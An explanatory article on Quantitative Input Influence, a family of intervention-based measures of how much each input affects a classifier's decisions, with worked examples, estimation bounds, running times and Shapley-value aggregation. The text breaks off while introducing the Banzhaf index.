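# Quantitative Input Influence: what it measures about a classifier and what it leaves out

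## The question the 2016 paper set out to answer

Quantitative Input Influence (QII) is a family of measures of how much each input to a decision-making program affects its decisions. Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick introduced it in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in San Jose, California, in May 2016. All three were then computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University.

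The programs in question are classifiers, which take a description of a case and assign the case to one of a few classes, such as "grant" or "refuse" for a loan application and "hire" or "reject" for a job application. Each item in the description is a feature, or input. A lender's classifier might use income, age, outstanding debts and years in the current job. Often a machine-learning algorithm, not a person, has produced the rule that leads from the features to the decision, by fitting it to records of past cases. The rule may consist of several hundred decision trees, which an engineer can print out but hardly understand as a whole.

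An analyst can compute QII without reading the classifier's rule, but needs black-box access, which Datta and colleagues define, as in software testing, as complete control of the inputs and a full view of the outputs. With this access, the analyst can change the stated income on a refused loan application, resubmit it to see whether the decision changes, and repeat this thousands of times. The applicant sees only one input and one output. Outside researchers who study targeted advertising through a website's public pages also lack this access, since they control only some of the inputs and know little about the other users. QII also requires a dataset of the cases on which the classifier operates, because the altered values are drawn from it. Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick (2017), in *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification*, warn that this kind of access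 may be a strong assumption, because the classifier must handle cases that make no sense. With medical records of men and women, for example, it might have to classify pregnant men.

The question of the 2016 paper is how to use that access to measure the influence of inputs on a system's decisions about individuals or groups. The answers would go into transparency reports, either on a single decision or on a system's decisions as a whole. Datta and colleagues use a predictive policing system to illustrate who the reports are for. The system forecasts crime from historical data and sends officers to the people high on its list. Someone the officers visit may want to know what part race or a recent criminal record played in the visit. The police force that operates the system could publish reports unprompted and test early on for racial discrimination. An oversight agency would have questions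 about the whole population, such as how much gender influences decisions overall or which inputs produce a difference between groups. The university's press release, *Transparency reports make AI decision-making accountable* (2016), also mentions loan applicants and medical patients.

The reports were meant to expose discrimination and errors in a person's data, such as a wrong entry in a credit file. Datta and colleagues also wrote that an explanation of an adverse decision can "provide guidance on how to reverse it" by identifying a factor in the credit profile that needs to improve. This aim is more demanding than the other two because it requires a feature that the applicant can change and whose change would bring approval. A high influence score does not guarantee either condition.

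Later work supports this worry for related methods. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) tested SHAP and LIME, two feature-scoring methods that companies commonly use to explain credit refusals. They found that changing the top-scoring features often would not have helped, and coined the phrase "reasons without recourse" for this result. For one person refused credit by a model, the SHAP explanation listed four features. Each was either impossible to change, like age, or could not by itself turn the refusal into an approval, like the share of available credit in use. Two other features, monthly income and multiple credit lines, could have done so, but neither was listed. Cheon and colleagues did not test QII, but SHAP divides up a prediction by the same game-theoretic rule that QII uses for personal reports, so their finding is at least a reason for caution.

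### Observing an association and intervening on an input

Correlations between features and outcomes in a classifier's past decisions are not enough to show which features drive it. Datta and colleagues illustrate this with a moving company whose hiring classifier receives each applicant's age, gender, weight-lifting ability, marital status and education. Men can generally lift more than women, so gender and lifting ability correlate with each other, and both correlate with the hiring decisions. Whether the classifier relies on gender or lifting ability matters a great deal in law, because a US employer who selects by lifting ability may be able to plead business necessity.

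Suppose that men and women apply in equal numbers, and that a classifier hires exactly those who can lift the required weight, who are 60% of the men and 20% of the women. A second classifier ignores lifting ability and hires men under 50 and women under 30. If 60% of the applicants of either sex are under 50 and 20% are under 30, it also hires 60% of the men and 20% of the women. Only the second classifier uses gender, but the correlation between gender and hiring is the same for both, and so is the ratio of the two hiring rates.

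An intervention can distinguish the two classifiers. The analyst takes every woman's record, replaces the gender value with one drawn at random from the applicant pool, leaves the other fields alone and runs each classifier again. The first classifier still hires 20% of the women. Under the second, half of the women now count as men and face the higher age limit, so the share hired rises to 40%. If the analyst replaces lifting ability instead, the first classifier hires 40% of the women, which is the share of all applicants who can lift the weight. The second still hires 20%.

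The classifier in the original example behaves like the first of these. It approves 20% of women. Randomising gender makes no difference, but randomising lifting ability increases women's hiring by 20%, so the analyst concludes that lifting ability has more influence than gender on whether women get the job. The same reasoning applies to a single applicant. In *Transparency reports make AI decision-making accountable*, Sen describes keeping the lifting ability fixed, varying the gender and checking whether the decision differs.

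Observing an association means finding which values occur together in existing records, while intervening means setting one value and watching the outcome. Sarpong and Commey (2026) make the same distinction in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its features. They judge that most of the methods they cover compute associations relative to some reference distribution, and that these associations support causal conclusions only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

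QII supports only a narrow causal conclusion, because the analyst edits a field in the applicant's record and doesn't change the applicant. Changing "female" to "male" leaves the lifting score as it was, so the experiment can show whether the classifier relies on the gender field, but not whether being a woman lowered someone's chances through lifting ability or anything else the classifier reads. *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering* (2017), which applies QII to predicted film ratings, likewise describes it as measuring the explicit use of a feature, not its use through correlated features. Explicit use is a sensible thing to measure for the moving company's legal position, but a gender influence of zero is compatible with a classifier that hires three times as many men as women, as the first classifier above does.

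### Earlier measures

Scrambling a feature to measure its effect was an old idea by 2016. In *Random Forests* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman used it to find out which variables matter to a random forest, a classifier that takes the majority vote of many decision trees. Each tree learns from a random sample of the data, which leaves some cases out. For each tree, Breiman shuffled the values of one variable among the left-out cases and ran those cases through the tree. He then collected the votes across all the trees and recorded how much the error rate had risen. In a dataset of votes by 435 members of the US Congress on 16 issues, shuffling the votes on a single issue tripled the error rate in telling Republicans from Democrats.

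Datta and colleagues acknowledge that their method is related to Breiman's, since shuffling a feature amounts to drawing its value independently from its own distribution, which is also their intervention. The methods differ in what they record afterwards. Breiman's measure, now known as permutation importance, records the change in accuracy. If shuffling a feature turns ten right answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones, the error rate stays the same, but twenty people have received a different decision, which would matter to anyone looking for discrimination. Measuring accuracy also requires the true class, which may not be available. A lender, for example, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

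Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) had already used game theory to explain single predictions in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*. They began with a flaw in methods that hide one feature at a time. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if at least one of two binary inputs is 1, and both inputs are 1. Hiding either input alone leaves the output certain to be 1, so these methods assign no importance to either. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead considered every subset of the inputs. With both hidden, the output is 1 in three of the four possible cases, so knowing the inputs raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1. Their method assigns half of this difference, 1/8, to each input.

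They used the Shapley value as their rule of division, as QII does, and showed how to approximate it by sampling for any classifier. They assumed that all values of a feature are equally likely, whereas QII takes the frequencies from the data. Datta and colleagues do not cite this work. Sarpong and Commey place this work first in their account of how such methods were used before SHAP, and treat QII as a related but distinct framework.

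The nearest predecessor came from Carnegie Mellon itself. In 2015 Datta, Datta and colleagues, in *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, proposed a measure that works by counting. (The four authors were Amit Datta, Anupam Datta, Ariel Procaccia and Zick.) Their starting point is a set *B* of profiles, each a list of feature values, together with the class, 0 or 1, that an unknown classifier has given to each. The influence of feature *i* is

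$$\chi_i = \sum_{a \in B} \;\; \sum_{b \in A_i :\, (a_{-i},\, b) \in B} \left| v(a_{-i}, b) - v(a) \right|$$

Here *v(a)* is the class of profile *a*, *Aᵢ* is the set of values that feature *i* can take, and *(a₋ᵢ, b)* is profile *a* with the value of feature *i* changed to *b*. χ counts the pairs of profiles in the dataset that differ only in feature *i* and have different classes. Each pair is counted twice, once from each profile. Because χ uses the absolute value, it is unsigned and doesn't show which outcome the feature favours.

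The argument for this formula is that, apart from a constant multiplier, it is the only measure that satisfies three axioms. A feature that never affects the class must score zero. Relabelling the features, or the values of a feature, must not affect the scores. If one splits the profiles of one class into two batches and scores each batch against the same profiles of the other class, the two scores must add up to the score for the whole set.

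Suppose a moving company's classifier has two yes-or-no features, gender and the ability to lift a certain weight, and hires everyone who can lift it. The count works well here if all four combinations of the features occur in the data. In the two pairs of profiles that differ only in gender, the outcomes match, so gender scores 0. In the two pairs that differ only in lifting ability, the outcomes differ, so lifting ability scores 4. But if the records contain only men who can lift the weight and women who cannot, the two remaining profiles differ in both features. No pair qualifies for the count, so both features score 0, even though lifting ability alone determines who is hired. The more strongly the features are correlated, the fewer usable pairs there are likely to be.

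Datta and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in 2015, and avoided it in their own experiment by creating the profiles themselves. They simulated users of Google's advertising system with every combination of two genders, three age bands and two languages, twelve profiles in all, and collected 32,451 advertisements from 1,200 browser sessions. Using a variant of χ for display frequencies, they found that the highest influence on any single advertisement was 0.167, for the effect of language on an advertisement written in Spanish. This is reassuring but unsurprising, and they called the results "illustrative rather than informative". Real data are seldom so complete, and Sliwinski and colleagues note that the 2015 measure can then yield zero influence because no profiles differ in only one feature.

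The 2016 paper removes the need for matching pairs. If the dataset has no woman who can lift the weight, the analyst makes up a record for one and runs the classifier on it. This requires black-box access to the classifier, whereas the 2015 measure needs only a list of past decisions. QII also accounts for how common each profile is, which the 2015 paper's basic count ignores and only its weighted extension covers.

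QII also lets the analyst choose what to measure influence on. This "quantity of interest", as Datta and colleagues call it, can be one person's outcome, a group's approval rate, or the gap between two groups' rates. The analyst can also change several inputs together, for cases in which changing any single input has no effect. Sarpong and Commey stress that QII separates the question about influence from the procedure for estimating the answer, so that a score has a definite meaning only once the analyst has fixed the intervention behind it.

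## Measuring the influence of one input

Unary QII, the simplest of the measures, turns the intervention on a single feature into a score. The analyst computes the quantity of interest, such as the share of women that the classifier hires, on the real records and again after randomising the feature. The score is the first result minus the second. In the notation of Datta and colleagues,

$$\iota^{Q}(i) = Q(X) - Q(X_{-i}U_i)$$

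Here ι (iota) stands for influence, *i* for the feature and *Q* for the quantity of interest. *X* is the record of a person picked at random from the population. *U* is the record of a second person, picked independently of the first, and *Uᵢ* is that person's value for feature *i*. *X₋ᵢ* is the first record without feature *i*, so *X₋ᵢUᵢ* is the first record with the second person's value filled in. For example, if the feature is income, a 60-year-old carpenter's record may be given the income of a 25-year-old nurse, while the carpenter's age and occupation stay the same.

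The replacement values follow the feature's own distribution. If 10% of applicants earn more than $100,000, then 10% of the altered records have an income above that amount, regardless of the applicant's age or occupation. This breaks any link between income and the other features.

When *Q* concerns a group, the original record *X* determines who belongs to it. A woman whose gender field is changed to "male" still counts among the women. In the moving company example, the influence of lifting ability on the women's hiring rate is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. The minus sign means that the women's hiring rate is lower with their actual lifting ability than it would be with randomly drawn values.

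In a later paper, Sliwinski and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, taking the value after the change minus the value before, and label the classes −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. Under their convention the same effect would be +0.4, so anyone comparing scores from two papers should first check the order of subtraction and the class labels.

### The five versions

Datta and colleagues define five versions of unary QII, three for individual decisions and two for groups.

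| Version | Quantity of interest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Individual's positive outcome | Probability that one person gets the positive class | Signed, −1 to 1 |
| Individual's actual outcome | Probability that one person gets the class they actually received | Unsigned, 0 to 1 |
| Average QII | The actual-outcome score, averaged over the population | Unsigned, 0 to 1 |
| Group's positive rate | Share of a group that gets the positive class | Signed, −1 to 1 |
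| Group disparity | Absolute difference between two groups' positive rates | Signed, −1 to 1 |

For a person with record *x*, let *c(x)* be the class, 1 for a positive decision and 0 for a negative one. The score for the positive outcome is

$$\iota^{x}_{\text{ind}}(i) = c(x) - P\big(c(x_{-i}U_i) = 1\big)$$

Suppose a bank's classifier rejects an application but would approve 30% of copies in which only the income is replaced with a random draw. The influence of income is then 0 − 0.3 = −0.3, so the applicant's actual income counts against approval.

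The sign of this score only reflects the decision. An approved applicant starts at 1, and randomising a feature cannot raise that, so no feature can score below zero. A refused applicant starts at 0, so no feature can score above zero. Unary scores therefore cannot show a refused applicant which features were in their favour. This restriction comes from the yes-or-no output. *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering* applies the same formula to a predicted film rating, which can rise or fall when a feature changes, so one film's features can have both positive and negative scores, measured in stars.

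The version for the actual outcome takes the decision the person received, whatever it was, as the starting point. Everyone then starts at 1, which gives

$$\iota^{x}_{\text{ind-act}}(i) = 1 - P\big(c(x_{-i}U_i) = c(x)\big) = P\big(c(x_{-i}U_i) \neq c(x)\big)$$

This unsigned score is the probability that a random value changes the decision, in which case Datta and colleagues call the feature pivotal. The refused applicant's income now scores 0.3, as does the income of an approved applicant who would lose the loan with 30% of the incomes drawn. For a yes-or-no classifier, the unsigned score is the absolute value of the signed score for the positive outcome.

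Average QII is the mean of the actual-outcome score over the population. Sen, Mardziel and colleagues (2018), in *Supervising Feature Influence*, express it as an expected disagreement. Each record scores 1 if its original and altered versions get different classes and 0 otherwise, so the average cannot be negative. Datta and colleagues use average QII to rank features by their overall importance to a classifier's decisions.

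For a group *Y*, the score compares the rate of positive decisions before and after the change:

$$\iota^{Y}_{\text{grp}}(i) = P\big(c(X)=1 \mid X \in Y\big) - P\big(c(X_{-i}U_i)=1 \mid X \in Y\big)$$

A group's influence score equals the average of its members' signed individual scores, so gains and losses cancel. If randomising age changes the decision from rejection to approval for 50 members of the group and from approval to rejection for 50 others, the group score is zero, whereas an average of the unsigned scores would include all 100 changes.

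Group disparity concerns the gap between a group and the rest of the population. Datta and colleagues start from the ratio of the two groups' positive rates, because of the "80% rule" in US employment, under which the selection rate of a protected group should be at least 80% of the rate for the others. But the ratio is unstable when few people get the positive class. If a company hires 2 of 1,000 women and 4 of 1,000 men, hiring two more women raises the ratio from 50% to 100%, while the difference between the rates falls only from 0.2 percentage points to zero. They therefore compute with the absolute difference:

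$$\iota^{Y}_{\text{disp}}(i) = Q^{Y}_{\text{disp}}(X) - Q^{Y}_{\text{disp}}(X_{-i}U_i)$$

In the moving company that hires on lifting ability alone, randomising it removes the entire 0.4 gap between men and women, so lifting ability scores 0.4 and gender scores zero. In the company that sets different age limits for men and women, gender scores 0.4 and lifting ability scores zero.

A positive score here means the gap is wider with the real values of the feature than with random ones, and a negative score means it is narrower. Because the gap is an absolute difference, the score does not show which group is ahead. If randomising a feature turned a lead for men into an equally large lead for women, the feature would score zero.

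A feature can have a high influence on group disparity without being a proxy, meaning a feature associated with the protected attribute, although Datta and colleagues call it "straightforward to observe" that such features are proxies. Suppose that applicants state which shift they want and which shift they can work, day or night, and that the classifier accepts those whose two answers match. Half of the men and half of the women want the day shift, and the answers match for all of the men and none of the women. Randomising the wanted shift gives everyone an even chance of acceptance and closes the gap completely, so the wanted shift scores 1. But the proxy is the combination of the two answers, because the wanted shift has no association with gender on its own.

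### A worked example

One example in the 2016 paper is a classifier with two features, age (old or young) and income (high or low), that accepts only old people with high incomes. Suppose half of the population is old, half has a high income, and the two features are independent, so each of the four combinations describes a quarter of the people.

The classifier accepts an old person with a high income, so the starting value is 1. A randomly drawn age is "old" half of the time, so randomising age lowers the probability of acceptance to 0.5, and the influence of age is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. For a young person with a high income, the starting value is 0 and the probability after randomisation is again 0.5, so the influence is −0.5. The classifier refuses people with a low income at any age, so the influence of age is zero for them.

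| Person | Decision | Age: positive outcome (signed) | Age: actual outcome (unsigned) | Income: positive outcome (signed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, high income | Accept | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Young, high income | Refuse | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Old, low income | Refuse | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Young, low income | Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Average QII of age is the mean of the unsigned scores, (0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.25. Income has the same Average QII by symmetry. Age would also score 0.25 if the classifier accepted young people with high incomes instead of old people with high incomes.

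A feature can score zero even though the classifier uses it. An old person with a low income meets the age requirement, but age scores zero because they would be refused at any age. For a young person with a low income, both features score zero because changing either one alone would not lead to acceptance, although changing both would. Shapley scores account for this joint effect by changing features together.

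The group versions measure an input's influence on outcomes for groups of people. The same classifier accepts half of the old people, but a quarter of them once their age is randomised, so the influence of age on their positive rate is 0.25. It accepts none of the young people, but a quarter of them after randomisation, so the influence for them is −0.25. Randomising age reduces the disparity between old and young from 0.5 to zero, which gives age a score of 0.5 for disparity. Randomising income leaves the disparity at 0.5, so income scores zero. Randomising age leaves the acceptance rate for the whole population at 25%, so the signed score for age is zero.

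### Why the population score can vanish

The last result does not depend on this particular classifier. Sen and colleagues write the distribution of the altered records as

$$P(X_{-i}U_i = x) = P(X_{-i} = x_{-i})\,P(U_i = x_i)$$

If feature *i* is independent of all the other features taken together, the distribution of the original records splits into the same two factors:

$$P(X = x) = P(X_{-i} = x_{-i})\,P(X_i = x_i)$$

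*Uᵢ* and *Xᵢ* have the same distribution, so the right-hand sides are equal. The altered population therefore contains every kind of record in the same proportion as the original. Any classifier assigns the same share of each population to the positive class, so the signed score for the whole population is zero.

Randomising an input changes who gets the positive class. In the example, randomising age moves an eighth of the population from accepted to rejected and another eighth from rejected to accepted. The signed population score subtracts one share from the other, and Average QII adds them. An analyst who computed only the signed score for the whole population would find no influence for any independent feature, even in a classifier that relies on all of them.

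When features are correlated, the signed population score depends on the correlation as well as on the classifier. Suppose that 40% of people are old with a high income, 40% are young with a low income and each of the other two combinations makes up 10%. The same classifier accepts 40% of this population. After the analyst randomises age, it accepts 25%, so age scores 0.15. If only 10% are old with a high income, 40% are old with a low income, 40% are young with a high income and 10% are young with a low income, randomising age raises the acceptance rate from 10% to 25% and the score is −0.15. The classifier's rule uses age in the same way in both populations, and the Average QII of age is 0.25 in each. For this classifier, the signed population score equals the covariance between being old and having a high income, which is the probability of both together minus the product of their separate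 probabilities.

### What the size of a score depends on

Average QII depends on how common each value of a feature is. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026), which concerns neural networks with yes-or-no inputs, defines a related measure of an input's influence as the probability that flipping the input changes the output. In the example, flipping age changes the decision for everyone with a high income, so this influence is 0.5. Average QII is 0.25 because a random draw leaves a person's age unchanged half of the time.

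For a yes-or-no feature that a share *p* of people have, the random draw differs from the real value with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.5 and tiny for rare features. Suppose a classifier refuses everyone with a particular disability, which 1% of applicants have, and accepts everyone else. Although disability alone determines the outcome, its Average QII is only 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.02. An oversight agency that looked only at a ranking by Average QII could easily miss the discrimination. The other versions reveal it at once. The influence of the disability field on the positive rate of disabled applicants is 0 − 0.99 = −0.99, and its influence on the disparity between them and the others is 1.

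The size of an input's influence also depends on the replacement values. Datta and colleagues allow interventions other than random draws, including one that replaces everyone's value with a fixed default. They suggest this for questions such as why a classifier treated one person differently from another. To compare an old person with a young one, both with high incomes, the analyst gives the old person the young person's age. The decision changes from acceptance to refusal, so age scores 1, while copying the income changes nothing and scores zero. Under the randomised intervention, age and income each scored 0.5 for the same old person. Both sets of scores are correct, but the first compares the old person with the young person and the second compares the old person with the population.

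If a classifier returns a probability for each class instead of a single decision, the analyst can also replace subtraction with a measure of distance between the two probability distributions, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This score is unsigned because a distance cannot be negative.

### Estimating the scores from a dataset

The definitions use the distribution of the whole population, which the analyst rarely knows. Datta and colleagues let a dataset *D* stand in for it and replace probabilities with shares of the records. For one person, the analyst fills in the feature value of each record in *D* in turn and counts how often the classifier gives the positive class. For the population, the analyst combines every record with every replacement value:

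$$\hat{P}\big(c(X_{-i}U_i)=1\big) = \frac{1}{|D|^2}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{u \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[c(x_{-i}u_i)=1\big]$$

|*D*| is the number of records, and the term in the sum is 1 when the classifier gives the altered record the positive class and 0 otherwise. The corresponding formula for group disparity in the 2016 paper lacks a division by |*D*|, which anyone implementing it has to add.

The main dataset in that paper, *adult*, contains US census data on about 31,000 people, so the double sum has nearly a billion terms for each feature. Many of these terms are duplicates. Gender, for example, takes only two values in this dataset, so an analyst can classify each record once with each value, using about 62,000 calls to the classifier, and weight the results by how often each value occurs. The full sum is much harder to compute for features with many values, such as income in dollars.

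Permutation importance poses the same problem. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) describes a similar measure that swaps a feature's values across all pairs of records. For samples too large for that, it proposes splitting the sample in half and swapping values between the halves. The all-pairs version leaves out cases where a record keeps its own value, since they would bias the estimate. The QII sum includes them, which makes the estimate of Average QII too low by a factor of 1 − 1/|*D*|, an error of 1% for 100 records and a negligible one for 31,000.

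For large datasets, Datta and colleagues estimate the sums by sampling. The analyst can draw *n* random pairs, each consisting of a person and a replacement value, and average the results. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the error of such an average. For *n* independent draws that all lie between 0 and 1,

$$P\big(|\text{estimate} - \text{true value}| \geq \varepsilon\big) \leq 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

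To keep the probability of an error of ε or more at or below δ, the analyst sets the right-hand side to δ and solves for *n*:

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For an error of 0.01 and a failure probability of 5%, this gives ln(40)/0.0002, or 18,445 samples. Datta and colleagues used 37,000 for the same targets, about twice as many as they needed. In their section on performance, they wrote the bound as 2exp(−*n*ε²), leaving out the factor of 2 that their general formula has in the exponent. The extra samples made the estimates more reliable, lowering the bound on the failure probability to about 0.1%.

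The required number of samples does not depend on the size of the dataset, so 18,445 would also be enough for a dataset of 31 million people. It does depend on precision, and halving the permitted error from 0.01 to 0.005 quadruples the number to about 74,000. An error of 0.01 matters little for a score of 0.25, but it could reverse the order of two features that score 0.02 and 0.03.

The guarantee covers one score at a time. The census classifier has 13 features, and with a 5% failure probability (δ) for each, the chance that at least one score is off could be much higher than 5%. To keep that chance to at most 5%, the analyst can divide δ by 13, which raises the requirement to about 31,300 samples per feature. The paper's 37,000 samples are still enough.

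Group disparity needs more care because it combines estimates for two groups. If each group's rate is within 0.01 of the truth, the difference between them may still be off by 0.02. The error can be larger when a group is small. If the analyst draws 37,000 people from the whole dataset, a group that makes up 1% of it contributes only about 370, and at a 5% failure probability the error bound for its rate grows to 0.07. The analyst can avoid this problem by drawing a separate sample from each group.

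If the classifier never uses a feature, the original and altered records in each pair get the same class, so the estimate of Average QII is exactly zero, even with a small sample.

Hoeffding's inequality also treats the classifier and the dataset as fixed. It bounds the error from sampling pairs instead of computing the full sum, but not the error from a dataset that represents the population badly. *A Central Limit Theorem for the permutation importance measure* (2024) addresses some of this wider uncertainty for Breiman's measure. It treats the records used to train the random forest as random draws and proves that the distribution of the importance score approaches a normal curve as the number of records grows.

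### Running times

Datta and colleagues timed their Python prototype on the census dataset with 37,000 samples for each computation. They ran it on an Intel i7 computer with 4 GB of memory. The times are in seconds. The Shapley and Banzhaf scores in the lower rows are two ways of averaging a feature's influence over different combinations of inputs.

| Computation | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Decision forest | Kernel SVM |
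|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group disparity | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 234.93 |
| Average QII | 0.85 | 0.77 | 1.12 | 322.82 |
| One person's Shapley scores | 6.85 | 7.78 | 9.30 | 2,522.3 |
| One person's Banzhaf scores | 6.77 | 7.64 | 10.34 | 2,413.3 |

Computing Average QII took more than five minutes with the kernel support vector machine (SVM), about 380 times as long as with logistic regression, and computing one person's Shapley scores took 42 minutes. To classify a case, the SVM computes the distances between that case and many stored training examples, and it repeats this for every altered record. Datta and colleagues judged the other three classifiers fast enough to give developers feedback in real time. They expected that optimisation could shorten the times considerably. Using the 18,445 samples that the formula requires would also have roughly halved the number of classifier calls.

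Sliwinski and colleagues later called heavy computation one of QII's two major drawbacks, referring to the Shapley version. In the timings, unary scores were slow to compute only when the classifier itself was slow. The number of samples is the same for any classifier, so the running time depends mostly on how long the classifier takes to process one record.

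## Combining inputs with the Shapley value

Unary scores are often zero for every feature, in which case a personal report based on them would explain nothing. Datta and colleagues trained a classifier on the *adult* census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and computed unary scores for the individual outcomes of 19,537 people. More than half of these people scored zero on all thirteen features, because replacing any single value did not change their classification.

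The young person with a low income in the earlier example also scores zero on both features, because the classifier accepts only people who are old and have a high income. Datta and colleagues argue that saying neither feature has influence would be misleading, so they change features together and divide the joint effect among those features.

### Set QII and marginal QII

Set QII treats a group of features *S* as if it were a single input:

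$$\iota^{Q}(S) = Q(X) - Q(X_{-S}U_S)$$

The analyst picks a second person at random and copies that person's values for all the features in *S* into the first person's record. Because the copied values come from one person, they keep their links with each other and lose only their links with the features outside *S*. If *S* contains every feature, the second person's record replaces the first.

Marginal QII is the influence that one more feature adds when the analyst has already randomised *S*:

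$$\iota^{Q}(i, S) = Q(X_{-S}U_S) - Q(X_{-S\cup\{i\}}U_{S\cup\{i\}}) = \iota^{Q}(S\cup\{i\}) - \iota^{Q}(S)$$

In the age and income example, a quarter of the population is old and has a high income, so anyone whose two features are both randomised has a 25% chance of acceptance. The signed set scores for the positive outcome are therefore as follows.

| Person | Age randomised | Income randomised | Both randomised |
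|---|---|---|---|
| Old, high income | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Young, high income | −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Old, low income | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Young, low income | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

The marginal influence of a feature depends on which features the analyst has already randomised. For the young person with a high income, randomising income first has no effect, because the classifier rejects young people at any income. If the analyst randomises age first, the chance of acceptance rises to 50%, and then randomising income lowers it to 25%. The marginal QII of income is therefore 0 when income is randomised first and −0.25 − (−0.5) = 0.25 when it is randomised after age.

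### Averaging over orders

Datta and colleagues average these marginal influences into one score per feature using the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. Political scientists also use it to measure voting power, which can differ considerably from the number of votes. In US presidential elections, for example, swing states such as Pennsylvania and Ohio tend to have more power over the result than California or Texas, which have more electors.

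Imagine that the analyst randomises the features one after another in a random order, and credits each feature with the change it causes at its turn. The Shapley value is a feature's average credit over all *n*! orders of the *n* features:

$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\sigma} \iota^{Q}\big(i, P_i(\sigma)\big)$$

Here σ is an order and *Pᵢ*(σ) is the set of features that come before *i* in it. Many orders put the same set before *i*, so one can also sum over sets and weight each set by the share of orders in which it comes first:

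$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\;\iota^{Q}(i,S)$$

*N* is the set of all features. The weight on each set *S* is the probability of drawing it by choosing a size from 0 to *n* − 1, with each size equally likely, and then choosing a set of that size at random.

With two features there are only two orders, so each score is the mean of two numbers. For the old person with a high income, age contributes 0.5 if it goes first and 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 if it goes second, so its score is 0.375. The next table gives the first-place and second-place values and their average for everyone.

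| Person | Age | Income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, high income | (0.5 + 0.25)/2 = 0.375 | (0.5 + 0.25)/2 = 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Young, high income | (−0.5 − 0.25)/2 = −0.375 | (0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.125 | −0.25 |
| Old, low income | (0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.125 | (−0.5 − 0.25)/2 = −0.375 | −0.25 |
| Young, low income | (0 − 0.25)/2 = −0.125 | (0 − 0.25)/2 = −0.125 | −0.25 |

The totals match the last column of the previous table. The young person with a low income had unary scores of zero for both features and now has −0.125 for each. The young person with a high income was refused but has a positive score for income. A unary score for the positive outcome cannot be positive for someone who was refused. Datta and colleagues use these signed scores in their personal transparency reports.

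If the quantity of interest is instead the outcome the person actually received, the Shapley scores of refused people change sign. The young person with a high income then has scores of 0.375 for age and −0.125 for income. Unary scores for the actual outcome are never negative, but Shapley scores can be, so a reader needs to know which outcome a chart refers to.

Thirteen features can be ordered in more than six billion ways, so in practice the analyst samples orders. One way is to draw a random order and a random second person, copy that person's values into the record one at a time in that order, and note how the decision changes after each copy. Each pass through the features takes 14 calls to the classifier and gives one observation of each feature's effect. Sarpong and Commey note that sampling orders gives an unbiased estimate and that exact computation is generally infeasible beyond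 about 20 features.

Each observation is −1, 0 or 1, so the range is twice as wide as it is for the probabilities behind the unary scores. Hoeffding's inequality therefore requires four times as many samples, about 73,800 for an error of 0.01 and a failure probability of 5%. With this procedure, the 37,000 samples used in the 2016 timings would guarantee an error of at most about 0.014 at the same failure probability.

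### Why the Shapley value

There are many ways to average marginal influences. Datta and colleagues defend their choice, the Shapley value, with three axioms, which they state for a general function *v* that assigns a value to every set of features. In QII, *v*(*S*) is the set influence of *S*.

- Symmetry: if adding *i* or adding *j* to any set that contains neither always gives the same value, the two features get the same score.
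- Efficiency: the scores of all features add up to *v*(*N*), the influence of randomising everything.
- Monotonicity: if the marginal influence of a feature is at least as high in one case as in another for every set *S*, its score is at least as high too, and it is strictly higher if the marginal influence is strictly higher for some set.

The economist Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies all three.

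By efficiency, an applicant's scores add up to the effect of randomising every feature, which replaces the applicant with a random member of the population. The signed scores for the positive outcome therefore add up to the applicant's decision, 1 or 0, minus the overall acceptance rate. At a bank that approves 90% of applications, a refused applicant's scores total −0.9 and an approved applicant's total 0.1. Large scores can therefore simply mean that the decision was unusual.

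To illustrate monotonicity, Datta and colleagues imagine someone who receives reports on two loan applications. If gender consistently had a larger effect on the first application, gender should have a higher score in the first report.

Shapley's original proof used a different set of axioms: symmetry, efficiency, dummy and additivity. Under the dummy axiom, a feature that never adds anything scores zero. Under additivity, each feature's score for *v*₁ + *v*₂ is the sum of its scores for the functions *v*₁ and *v*₂. Datta and colleagues rejected additivity as a starting point because it "makes little intuitive sense" for QII. They argued that it would imply that multiplying the quantity of interest by a constant multiplies every influence by the same constant, which they found hard to justify.

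This objection is weak, because an analyst who records approval rates in percentage points instead of fractions should get scores 100 times as large. The choice of axioms also doesn't change the scores, because the Shapley value satisfies additivity however it is derived. Additivity is even useful, since it makes a group's Shapley score for the positive rate equal the average of its members' scores.

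### The Banzhaf and Deegan–Packel indices

The Banzhaf index gives every set the same weight:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \iota^{Q}(i,S)$$

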